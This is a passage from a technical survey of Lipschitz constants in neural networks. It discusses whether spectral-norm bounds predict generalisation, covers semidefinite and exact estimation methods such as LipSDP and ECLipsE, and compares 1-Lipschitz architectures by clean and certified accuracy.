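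One would expect this pattern even if norms had no influence on the gap. An untrained network has small weights and almost no gap, and both usually grow as it fits the training data. Any quantity that rises during training, including the number of epochs, will therefore correlate with the gap.

Jiang and colleagues removed this shared trend by comparing networks that had all reached the same training loss. Another check is to keep training after the network has fitted its data. When Zhang and Louis did this with a ResNet-50 using Adam, the spectral distance kept rising while test error changed little, so the two need not move together after fitting.

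### What rankings say about a deliberate constraint

Defenders of layer-wise control can reply that none of these experiments tests it. Jiang and colleagues did not limit any spectral norms. The norms in their study differed because of choices about depth, dropout and the learning rate, each of which affects training in many other ways. Someone using layer-wise control deliberately caps the norms and holds those choices fixed.

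Both findings can be true of the same networks. Suppose a network without dropout has a product of 100 and a gap of 15 percentage points, and that adding dropout raises the product to 1,000 and lowers the gap to 10. Dropout has then produced a negative correlation between the product and the gap. A cap that halves both products might still lower the gaps, from 15 to 13 without dropout and from 10 to 9 with it.

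The sceptics largely accept this distinction. Jiang and colleagues list regularisation as a separate way to evaluate a measure, and they chose correlation because the results of regularising are hard to interpret. Zhang and Louis cite Gouk and colleagues, and Yoshida and Miyato, as finding that enforcing Lipschitz continuity often improves performance on new data. The gains from layer-wise projection on VGG19 do not depend on whether the product can rank uncapped networks.

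However, this reply weakens the usual argument for capping the norms, which relies on a bound whose penalty shrinks with the product of the norms, however the product came to be small. If dropout and high learning rates raise the product and still narrow the generalisation gap, the product cannot be the main thing that determines the gap. A cap that helps may then do so for another reason, such as its effect on the learning rate or on the overall size of the weights.

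Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the point with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Its training rule finds the smallest weights that give every example at least a fixed score, and the test error has a provable bound that grows with the length of the weight vector. Among classifiers trained by this rule, a longer vector means a narrower margin, so the length is informative about the test error. But halving the weights after training changes no predictions. The length predicts the error only because of how the training rule produced it, so shrinking the weights directly does not reduce the error.

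Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, is the closest thing to a deliberate constraint in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Stronger weight decay narrowed the generalisation gap, with a correlation of 0.735. The product of Frobenius norms followed the gap closely (0.731), while the product of spectral norms had a slightly negative score (−0.142). Weight decay therefore narrowed the gap in these networks without consistently lowering the spectral product. This shows that constraining the weights can narrow the gap in a way that the spectral product does not track, but it does not show that a cap on spectral norms would fail.

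None of the four large studies varied a cap on the spectral norms. Adding one as an eighth setting in such a grid would test the two claims together. The score for that setting would show whether the product predicts changes in the gap caused by the cap, and the test errors would show whether the cap helps at each depth, learning rate and dropout level.

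## Whether the constant is at fault or the way it is estimated

Jiang and colleagues found that the product of spectral norms ranks networks poorly by generalisation. That product is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the constant itself might still predict generalisation. This argument has some force, because the product depends on features of the weights that don't affect what a network computes.

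### How the product becomes loose

Kuang and colleagues give an extreme example with two ReLU neurons in a row. The first computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and the second computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. Each weight has norm 1000, so the product bound is a million. But $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is zero for every $x$ and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

Biases, the fixed numbers added before each activation, can have a similar effect. For example, suppose a hidden layer has 100 ReLU neurons that all receive the input $x$ with weight 1, and their output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the true constant is 0. If instead the neurons with output weight −1 have a bias of 1 and the others have a bias of −1, only the first group is active between $x=-1$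 and $x=1$. Their slopes add up, and the constant is 50. The weights are the same in both networks, so any formula that uses only the weights gives both the same value.

### The same function with any product

The third cause of looseness weakens the product of norms as a predictor the most. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Rescaling every neuron in a layer by the same number also leaves the product of norms unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron usually changes it.

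The two-layer network from the start, with diagonal weight matrices (3, 1) and (1, 2), has a product bound of 6 and a true constant of 3. Multiplying the second neuron's incoming weight by 1000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1000 leaves the function unchanged but gives the matrices (3, 1000) and (1, 0.002). Their spectral norms are 1000 and 1, so the product bound rises to 1000. A different rescaling, to $(\sqrt3, \sqrt2)$ and $(\sqrt3, \sqrt2)$, also preserves the function and lowers the bound to 3, the true constant.

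Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large product bound. Equivalent networks have the same test error and generalisation gap. A predictor based on the product alone therefore gives different forecasts for identical functions, and any success it has must depend on how training distributes the weights. Ordinary training is not designed to produce wildly unbalanced neurons, so the product could still correlate with the gap in practice, but the correlation could change with the optimiser or the initial weights.

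The networks of Jiang and colleagues could also be rescaled without changing the function they compute. Even after merging each normalisation layer into its convolution, one can change the merged norms by doubling a channel's normalisation scale and shift and halving the next layer's weights on that channel.

This objection does not invalidate the generalisation bounds, because they hold for all weight settings at once. To get the smallest penalty, one can rescale the neurons before applying the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. For ranking networks, the smallest product over all rescalings is also better defined than the product computed from the trained weights.

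### Semidefinite bounds

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. ReLU also never reverses their order. Together, these mean that if a neuron's input rises by some amount, its output rises by between zero and that amount. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) use this fact in LipSDP, the method they introduce in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

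Compare two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the resulting change in what enters neuron $i$, and $\Delta a_i$ the change in what leaves it. Since $\Delta a_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z_i$, the product $\Delta a_i(\Delta a_i - \Delta z_i)$ is never positive. Suppose we can find non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ such that

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta a_i(\Delta a_i - \Delta z_i) \ \ge\ 0$$

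for every conceivable $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$. The sum is zero or negative in the real network, so the first two terms together cannot be negative, and $L$ is a valid bound. The condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest such $L$ is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software can solve.

The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, which has two hidden neurons, illustrates this gain. Its product bound is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt{2} \approx 5.1$. The semidefinite bound is 3, because the two neurons cannot change the output in the same direction when $x$ moves. The true constant is 1, since $f(x)$ equals $x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise. LipSDP cannot find this because it does not use the biases, and the same weights can give a slope of 3 with different biases. If the second neuron had a bias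 of −10, for example, only the first would be active for $x$ between 0 and 5, and the slope there would be 3.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants, with one multiplier $\lambda$ per layer, one per neuron, or additional multipliers for pairs of neurons. The last was meant to be the most accurate. Unlike the per-layer version, the per-neuron version gives the same answer however we rescale the neurons, which removes the defect described above. The pairwise version is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample, a network that approximates a cosine and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, for which the method allows arbitrarily small values of $L$.

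The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows as $n^4m^4$ for $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the constant of a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

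*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) avoids the cuts. It splits the large matrix condition exactly into a sequence of small ones and solves them layer by layer, passing a matrix from each layer to the next. The computation grows as $nm^4$. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small optimisation problem with a formula, and its computation grows as $nm^3$. The table gives the paper's results for random ReLU networks with 80 neurons per layer, computed on a laptop.

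| Layers | ECLipsE, share of product bound | Time | ECLipsE-Fast, share of product bound | Time | LipSDP (per neuron), time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 | 28 s | 0.88 | 0.05 s | 303 s |
| 50 | 0.67 | 82 s | 0.82 | 0.09 s | over 15 min |
| 100 | 0.56 | 157 s | 0.75 | 0.14 s | over 15 min |

When LipSDP finished, its bound was almost identical to ECLipsE's. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, along with newer variants that still scale well and often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast.

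Width is harder to handle than depth. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes once the layers had 300 neurons, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds even with 1,000 neurons per layer. Writing out a convolution's full matrix lets one treat it as an ordinary layer, but a convolution with 64 output channels at 32 by 32 resolution has 65,536 outputs. If the time grows with the cube of the width, ECLipsE-Fast would need about a day for each such layer. Xu and Sivaranjani left methods designed for convolutions and residual networks to future work.

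### How much of the gain is only rescaling

Kuang and colleagues asked how much of the improvement comes from balancing the neurons. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST until it reached 97% test accuracy, then computed three upper bounds on its Lipschitz constant.

| Method | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | negligible |
| Product after optimal rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
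| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

The rescaling alone achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. When the network was trained with an adaptive optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum, the difference between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bounds almost disappeared. In a network this shallow, even the ordinary product is only 1.5 times the semidefinite bound. Looseness of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar networks, but it is far smaller than the gap of 40 orders of magnitude that Khromov and Singh found between their two bounds for ResNet50.

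Kuang and colleagues also argue that the product becomes a tighter bound when training penalises it. They prove this for a simple case in which a stack of linear layers has to compute the identity function, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For example, one layer can scale two directions by 4 and 1, and the next can scale them by 1/4 and 1. Together they compute the identity, but the product of their Lipschitz constants is 4. The product reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when every layer stretches all directions equally. A large network has many weight settings that give nearly the same function, so a penalty can lower the product while hardly changing what the network computes.

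This matters more for control than for prediction. In a test on MNIST, networks were trained to minimise training loss under a limit on their certified Lipschitz constant. At a limit of 10, a ReLU network trained with a penalty on the product of its layers' constants had 7.5 times the training loss of Sandwich, a design based on semidefinite bounds. At limits of about 60 and above, its loss was slightly lower than Sandwich's. Replacing ReLU with paired sine and cosine activations, which preserve the length of every small step, gave the lowest loss of all six methods at seven of the ten limits. So the product may be reasonable to constrain, even though it describes unconstrained networks poorly.

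### Tighter than the product, but how close to the truth

Most comparisons of these methods rank them against one another, since nobody knows the true constant. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, and the published comparisons support their objection. On networks trained on MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP tighter than CPLip, a method whose computation grows exponentially with depth. On Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks, wherever CPLip finished, its bounds were between 36% and 45% lower than those of LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron. If CPLip's bounds are valid, the LipSDP bounds were more than 1.5 times the true constant in each of these networks.

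Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds almost coincide with the true constant on MNIST. They judge this by comparing the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. But that norm can exceed the true constant, as in the example with weights of 1000 and −1000, where the norm is a million and the true constant is zero.

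Piat and colleagues built ReLU networks with a known constant of 1 by aligning the most stretched direction of each layer with that of the next. A version of LipSDP recovered this value well. Results from SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's estimator, depended on its solver, and random sampling of the input space became less accurate as the number of inputs grew. But the product bound is also exactly 1 for these networks, so the test does not show how accurate a method is when the directions are misaligned and the product bound is loose. The LipSDP version they tested was also the pairwise one, which the cosine counterexample had already ruled out.

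A theoretical result suggests that the remaining error can be enormous. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with random Gaussian weights, as they are before training. For $d$ inputs, $D$ hidden layers and no biases, they proved that the true Euclidean constant of a sufficiently wide network is, up to a fixed factor,

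$$\sqrt{d\,(1+\ln D)}.$$

Going from one hidden layer to 20 only doubles this expression. With the same weights, each square hidden matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.8, and the product of 20 such norms is about a billion. The theorem requires much wider networks than those of Xu and Sivaranjani, so it does not strictly apply to them. Still, a method that lowers the product by a quarter at 20 layers has almost certainly removed very little of the excess.

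The same analysis shows that, in these random networks, the gradient norm at any single point chosen in advance is within a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\ln D}$ of the global constant, again up to a fixed factor. At least before training, then, a measurement at one data point is far closer to the true constant than a certified upper bound is. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained networks to future work. If something similar holds for trained networks, the dispute between global and local measures is partly about bad estimates of the global constant.

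### Exact search and local bounds

Exact methods exist for small networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* computes the constant by solving a mixed-integer program with an on/off variable for every ReLU neuron. The MNIST network above has 200 hidden neurons, which gives about $10^{60}$ conceivable on/off patterns. Solvers can discard large groups of patterns without checking each one, and they usually finish well before the exponential worst case. The method covers networks with a single output and measures length by the sum or the maximum of absolute values.

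Bounding the constant only within a small region takes less computation. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, take a ball around a chosen input and compute, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can receive. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 throughout the ball if its range is entirely positive, and slope 0 if its range is entirely negative. Only the remaining neurons need the full slope interval from 0 to 1. In the example of Kuang and colleagues, inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 send the second neuron values between −1.5 million and −0.5 million, so the method can set its slope to 0. A global semidefinite bound would still be at least a million.

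This calculation uses the biases, and its running time grows only linearly with depth. The bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrinks, but its advantage fades as the ball grows because more neurons can be either on or off. The method gives a certified bound on local sensitivity, which Khromov and Singh could only estimate from below, but so far only for feed-forward networks.

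### The scale of the scores

Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not predict generalisation on its own, because multiplying every output score by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any predicted class. A more accurate estimate would not help, because the constant itself has changed.

Dividing the constant by the margin removes the effect of rescaling the network's scores. Suppose a network has a constant of 20 and classifies a training image with margin 10. Multiplying its scores by ten raises the constant to 200 and the margin to 100, so the ratio is still 2 and the certified radius is still about 0.35. In general, the ratio is the inverse of the certified radius, apart from a factor of $\sqrt2$. Because that radius is a distance between inputs, the ratio does not depend on the units of the scores.

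Dividing by the margin works only for the true Lipschitz constant or for an estimate that does not change when hidden neurons are rescaled. Rescaling a hidden neuron changes the product of norms but not the margins, so the product divided by the margin is still arbitrary. This may be one reason the division barely improved the product's average score in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

Even the exact constant can change without affecting any prediction or margin, because the same input-dependent quantity can be added to every score. In a network with ten classes, adding $100x_1$ to every score, where $x_1$ is the first pixel, makes the score vector move by an extra 316 for each unit of change in that pixel. Kuang and colleagues prevent this by having the network produce nine numbers and converting them into ten scores that always sum to zero. One could also apply the Lipschitz bound to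 differences between scores.

Finally, two networks can agree on every prediction and still have different ratios. Consider inputs between −1 and 1, labelled by their sign, with training points at −1 and 1. The functions $x$ and $x^3$ both classify every input correctly, and both have a score of size 1 at the training points. Their Lipschitz constants on the interval are 1 and 3. The ratio cannot be lower than the inverse of the distance from a training point to the decision boundary. The ratio for $x$ equals this minimum and the ratio for $x^3$ is three times as large, although both functions have zero test error. Test error depends only on which score is highest, so the scores can have a steeper maximum slope, and therefore a larger constant, without any change in test error.

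Each training example also has its own margin, so there is no single margin to divide by. Using the smallest gives a guarantee for the whole training set, but one mislabelled image can determine the result. Using the median ignores the examples nearest to the boundary.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have ranked a large collection of trained networks by a tight certified bound and compared that ranking with their test errors. Fazlyab and colleagues mention generalisation as a use for their bounds but leave it to future work. Khromov and Singh avoided tighter estimates because the computation required would have limited them to small data sets such as MNIST, or CIFAR-10 at most.

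The nearest evidence is mixed. Gamba and colleagues found that, among networks that fitted their training data, those with larger empirical constants had higher test error, but they computed these constants at the training points and did not certify them. Gonon's exact constants correlated moderately with the generalisation gap in a problem with one input variable.

Fazlyab and colleagues computed tight Lipschitz bounds for a few small MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, while varying the strength of two robust training methods. When test accuracy dropped, the bound dropped too, the opposite of what should happen if a smaller constant simply predicted better generalisation. This is weak evidence against the constant, because strong robust training can prevent a network from fitting its data and they did not divide the bound by the margin. They also trained ReLU and leaky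 ReLU networks to 97% test accuracy, and the constants were larger with leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero.

The networks that Kuang and colleagues trained on MNIST under limits from 10 to 100 support the same conclusion. Test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for all six methods and all ten limits. A tenfold difference in the certified bound made almost no difference to test error on this easy task, though accuracies this close together leave little variation for any measure to predict.

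A direct test on small networks would be feasible. At 4 minutes 46 seconds each, ECLipsE could process 2,187 networks, the number in Jiang and colleagues' main grid, in about a week on one computer. But in such shallow networks the semidefinite bound and the rescaled product are often close, so both might rank the networks in nearly the same order. The comparison would be most informative for deep convolutional networks, where the product is least believable, but the certified methods cannot yet handle them.

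## Whether tighter constraints help or cost accuracy

Capping each layer's Lipschitz constant at 2 still allows VGG19 as a whole to have a constant above 500,000, which is too large for a useful guarantee about any photograph. Researchers who want guarantees usually build networks with a constant of at most 1. Tightening the limit this far can change the generalisation gap, accuracy on ordinary test images and robustness, but these do not all improve together.

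### Layers that preserve length

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But this usually leaves the other singular values below 1, and the shrinkage accumulates across layers. A vector that each layer scales by 0.8 keeps about 1% of its length after 20 layers. The network's output then changes much less with its input than the limit allows, and its margins are too small to give useful certified radii.

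Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. A square orthogonal matrix preserves the distance between any two inputs, so the product bound is exact for a stack of them.

An ordinary training step would not keep a weight matrix orthogonal. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three remedies. The first, used in Parseval networks, adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but they become only approximately orthogonal. The second computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters $\theta$ with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$. For a two-by-two matrix, $\theta - \theta^\top$ has zeros on the diagonal and $-a$ and $a$ off it, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $a$, so the result is a rotation whatever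 value training gives $a$. The third changes the optimiser so that each step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Convolutions are harder to orthogonalise because their full matrices are so large. Some methods use a Fourier transform to split a convolution into one small matrix per frequency, then orthogonalise each matrix. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) analysed seven kinds of convolutional layer. In five of them, the computation needed to enforce the constraint grows with the cube of the number of channels, so large networks take a lot of computation to train.

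### Why ReLU is a poor fit

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is 0 for negative inputs, so it erases any difference between them. This matters little when later layers can amplify the differences that remain, but a network with a strict Lipschitz limit cannot compensate in this way.

The absolute value function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) showed that plain ReLU networks with layer norms of at most 1 cannot represent it. Without that limit, a network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Both layers then have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, and dividing each by $\sqrt2$ to meet the limit turns the output into $|x|/2$.

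"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger number followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix and gradients keep their length. To represent $|x|$, a network can use first-layer weights of $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, which give the pair $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. MaxMin turns this into $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and the same two weights in the second layer give exactly $|x|$.

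*Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves that several activations, including GroupSort, the absolute value and a version of ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs, are equally expressive under this constraint on any bounded region. Plain ReLU can represent only some of the same functions.

Residual connections can also make up for ReLU's weakness. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced the layer

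$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

which always has a constant of at most 1. With a single weight of −1 and no bias, it computes $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is $|x|$. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant, provided that it has a single output. For functions with several outputs, such as most classifiers, they know of no such proof for any architecture.

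### Any decision boundary is possible

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not make a classifier less accurate. A classifier's predictions depend only on which score is highest, so dividing all the scores of a trained network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions. The constraint therefore limits how steep the scores are, but not the shape of the boundary between classes. It does reduce accuracy in regression, where a network with constant 1 cannot fit a line of slope 3, for example.

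In experiments, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 learned a decision boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at ever smaller scales. Another such network reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

The rescaled network in the division argument is no more robust than the original. If an image was 0.001 from the decision boundary before the division, it still is afterwards, and its margin is now correspondingly tiny. The argument also does not show that training will find an accurate network when the limit applies from the start.

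### The loss function and its temperature

Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss function. Suppose the training points are −0.1 and 0.1, with labels −1 and 1. The function $f(x) = x$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and classifies both points correctly, with scores of size 0.1. The logistic loss for a correct score of size $s$ is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which here is about 0.644. A network that outputs zero everywhere can't separate the points, yet its loss is only slightly higher, at 0.693. Multiplying each score by 100 inside the loss reduces the loss of $f$ to $\ln(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.00005, without changing the network, its predictions or its certified radii.

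The multiplier can also change which network has the lowest loss. Suppose nine training points at 0.2 have label 1 and a single point at 0 has label −1. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can change by at most 0.2 between them. Without a multiplier, the lowest-loss scores are about 2.0 at the single point and 2.2 at the other nine. The network then gets the single point wrong, because confident scores on the majority reduce the loss by more than the one mistake adds. With a multiplier of 100, the lowest-loss scores are about −0.09 and 0.11, and all ten predictions are correct. In a similar experiment with two clusters per class, Béthune and colleagues found that networks trained with a low multiplier treated the smaller clusters as noise.

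They call the multiplier the temperature. Other researchers instead divide the scores by the temperature, so Prach and colleagues' temperature of 0.25 is a multiplier of 4.

A small convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with a suitable loss. It used no batch normalisation, residual connections or dropout. Gouk and colleagues measured a similar 88.4% for VGG19 without a Lipschitz cap or batch normalisation, although the training set-ups differed. A network can therefore reach respectable accuracy with a constant of 1, at least on a data set of this size.

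A multiplier of 100 with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is equivalent to no multiplier with a constant of 100. It is therefore hard to judge how strict a limit of 1 is without knowing how large a margin the loss requires.

### What happens to the generalisation gap

The network that memorised random labels had a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its training accuracy was still about 99 percentage points higher than its test accuracy. Its test accuracy could only be about 1%, the rate for guessing among 100 classes. If limiting the constant narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, it must do so in combination with the loss.

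Béthune and colleagues tested this by training one convolutional architecture on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a range of multipliers. At low multipliers, training and validation accuracy were close, but both levelled off at a low value because the network underfitted. At higher multipliers, closing the gap between them took more images. The unconstrained network had a large gap. As the multiplier increased, the constrained networks approached roughly the unconstrained network's validation accuracy.

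Varying the constraint while keeping the architecture and data the same gives some of the clearest evidence that a tighter constraint narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. But a tight constraint narrows the gap largely by making the network fit its training data less well, which does not improve test accuracy.

Béthune and colleagues also offer two theoretical guarantees. The first is that, for functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable test loss as the training set grows. This is not true of unconstrained networks in general. The second covers classifiers that abstain when their score is smaller than a margin $m$. With $n$ input dimensions, their VC dimension lies between $(1/m)^n V$ and $(3/m)^n V$, where $V$ is the volume of the input region divided by that of a ball of radius 1.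 Neither bound depends on the size of the network, and Béthune and colleagues conclude that, with a suitable margin, the network can be as large as one likes without risking overfitting.

That conclusion is too strong for images. For the 784 pixels of MNIST and a margin of 1, even the lower of the two limits is about $10^{650}$, so no realistic training set is large enough for the guarantee to apply. Xu and Mannor's cells are so numerous for the same reason.

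Limiting the Lipschitz constant may reduce the generalisation gap more at some network sizes than at others. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that double descent disappeared in networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound. This agrees with Khromov and Singh's finding that spectral caps lowered the peak in test loss near the interpolation threshold.

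Béthune and colleagues also give a reason the constant of an unconstrained network is a poor predictor. They prove that as the cross-entropy loss on the training set approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. In a network trained on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. The constant thus depends partly on how long the network was trained.

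### Clean and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy counts only the correct predictions whose certified radius exceeds a threshold, while clean accuracy is ordinary test accuracy. The table gives results in per cent for three networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first comes from *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022), and BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The CIFAR-100 figures are for a ten-layer network with orthogonal convolutions, which Meunier and colleagues trained to compare with their own.

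| Network and data | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, CIFAR-10 (2022) | 77.9 | 63.5 | 47.2 | 32.1 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 (2025) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| Orthogonal convolutions, CIFAR-100 (2021) | 48.2 | 34.3 | 22.7 | 14.0 |

In Gouk and colleagues' journal version, the uncapped VGG19 scored 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and 65.5% on CIFAR-100, and the uncapped wide residual network scored 95.1% and 77.9%. BRONet's clean accuracy is 9 to 14 points lower than these on CIFAR-10, and the older network's is 17 to 30 points lower on CIFAR-100. The networks differ in size and training, so these differences are only a rough guide to how much the constraint lowers accuracy. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* also states that convolutional networks with a constant of 1 often perform significantly worse than standard ones.

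Most of this drop in accuracy seems to come from demanding large margins. Béthune and colleagues' small network had the same limit of 1 and scored 88.2% on clean images, more than BRONet. Certification methods are designed to give up some clean accuracy. Prach and colleagues, for example, ran 16 random trials of the learning rate and weight decay for each configuration and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Their loss function rewards a margin twice as large as that radius requires. Brau and colleagues note that a lower multiplier raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further.

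In return, these networks provide a guarantee that ordinary training does not, a certified radius within which no change to the image can alter the classification. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the image eliminated it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

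The guaranteed distances are still small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a change of total length 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by less than one of the 256 brightness levels. If an adversary can change every number by up to 8 levels, the total change can reach a length of 1.74, about 12 times as long. BRONet's accuracy under such attacks was 21.0%. Networks trained to resist them have certified accuracies of about 35%, but their clean accuracy is 49% to 52%.

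A certificate can also be wrong because of how a program computes it. The power method can underestimate a layer's norm, which can make the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and co-authors audited a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

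### Too little capacity or too little data

When constrained networks lose accuracy on clean images, several studies suggest that the cause is difficulty fitting the training data rather than poor generalisation. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, observe that fitting the training data generally seems harder for these networks than generalising. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, find that the leading methods tend to underfit. Lai and colleagues tried to make networks learn larger margins and concluded that limited capacity prevented it. Their loss function therefore stops rewarding a larger margin once an image's margin is large enough, which leaves more capacity for other images.

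If a network is underfitting, a tighter limit cannot improve test accuracy by reducing overfitting and can only make the fit worse. The mild caps on VGG19 worked on a network that fitted its training data easily.

Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, and Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8% from adding artificially generated images. Robust generalisation therefore remains difficult even when the gap between ordinary training and test accuracy is small.

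Adding parameters has had mixed results. On Tiny ImageNet, Wang and Manchester's network had a certified accuracy of 24.7% at radius 36/255. SLL, a competing design, reached 19.5% with four times as many parameters, and still did worse than their network with 28 times as many (1.1 billion). On CIFAR-100, however, an SLL network with nine times as many parameters did better than theirs. How a design enforces the Lipschitz limit can therefore matter more than its size. Kuang and colleagues' comparison on MNIST supports this, since six designs with the same limit had very different training losses.

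Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. Most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer, and their gains levelled off quickly as they grew. LipNeXt updates its weights directly on the set of orthogonal matrices. The steps are small enough that a few terms of a power series approximate the matrix exponential well, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

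LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. It proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks, and its accuracy kept rising with size. It also had the best clean and certified accuracy of any Lipschitz-constrained network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Part of the accuracy lost in earlier work was therefore due to small networks and inefficient training rather than to the constraint itself.

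### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers are harder to constrain because self-attention multiplies parts of the input by one another. The input is a list of vectors called tokens. For each token, attention computes its dot product with every token, converts these products to weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Trained matrices transform the tokens during this computation.

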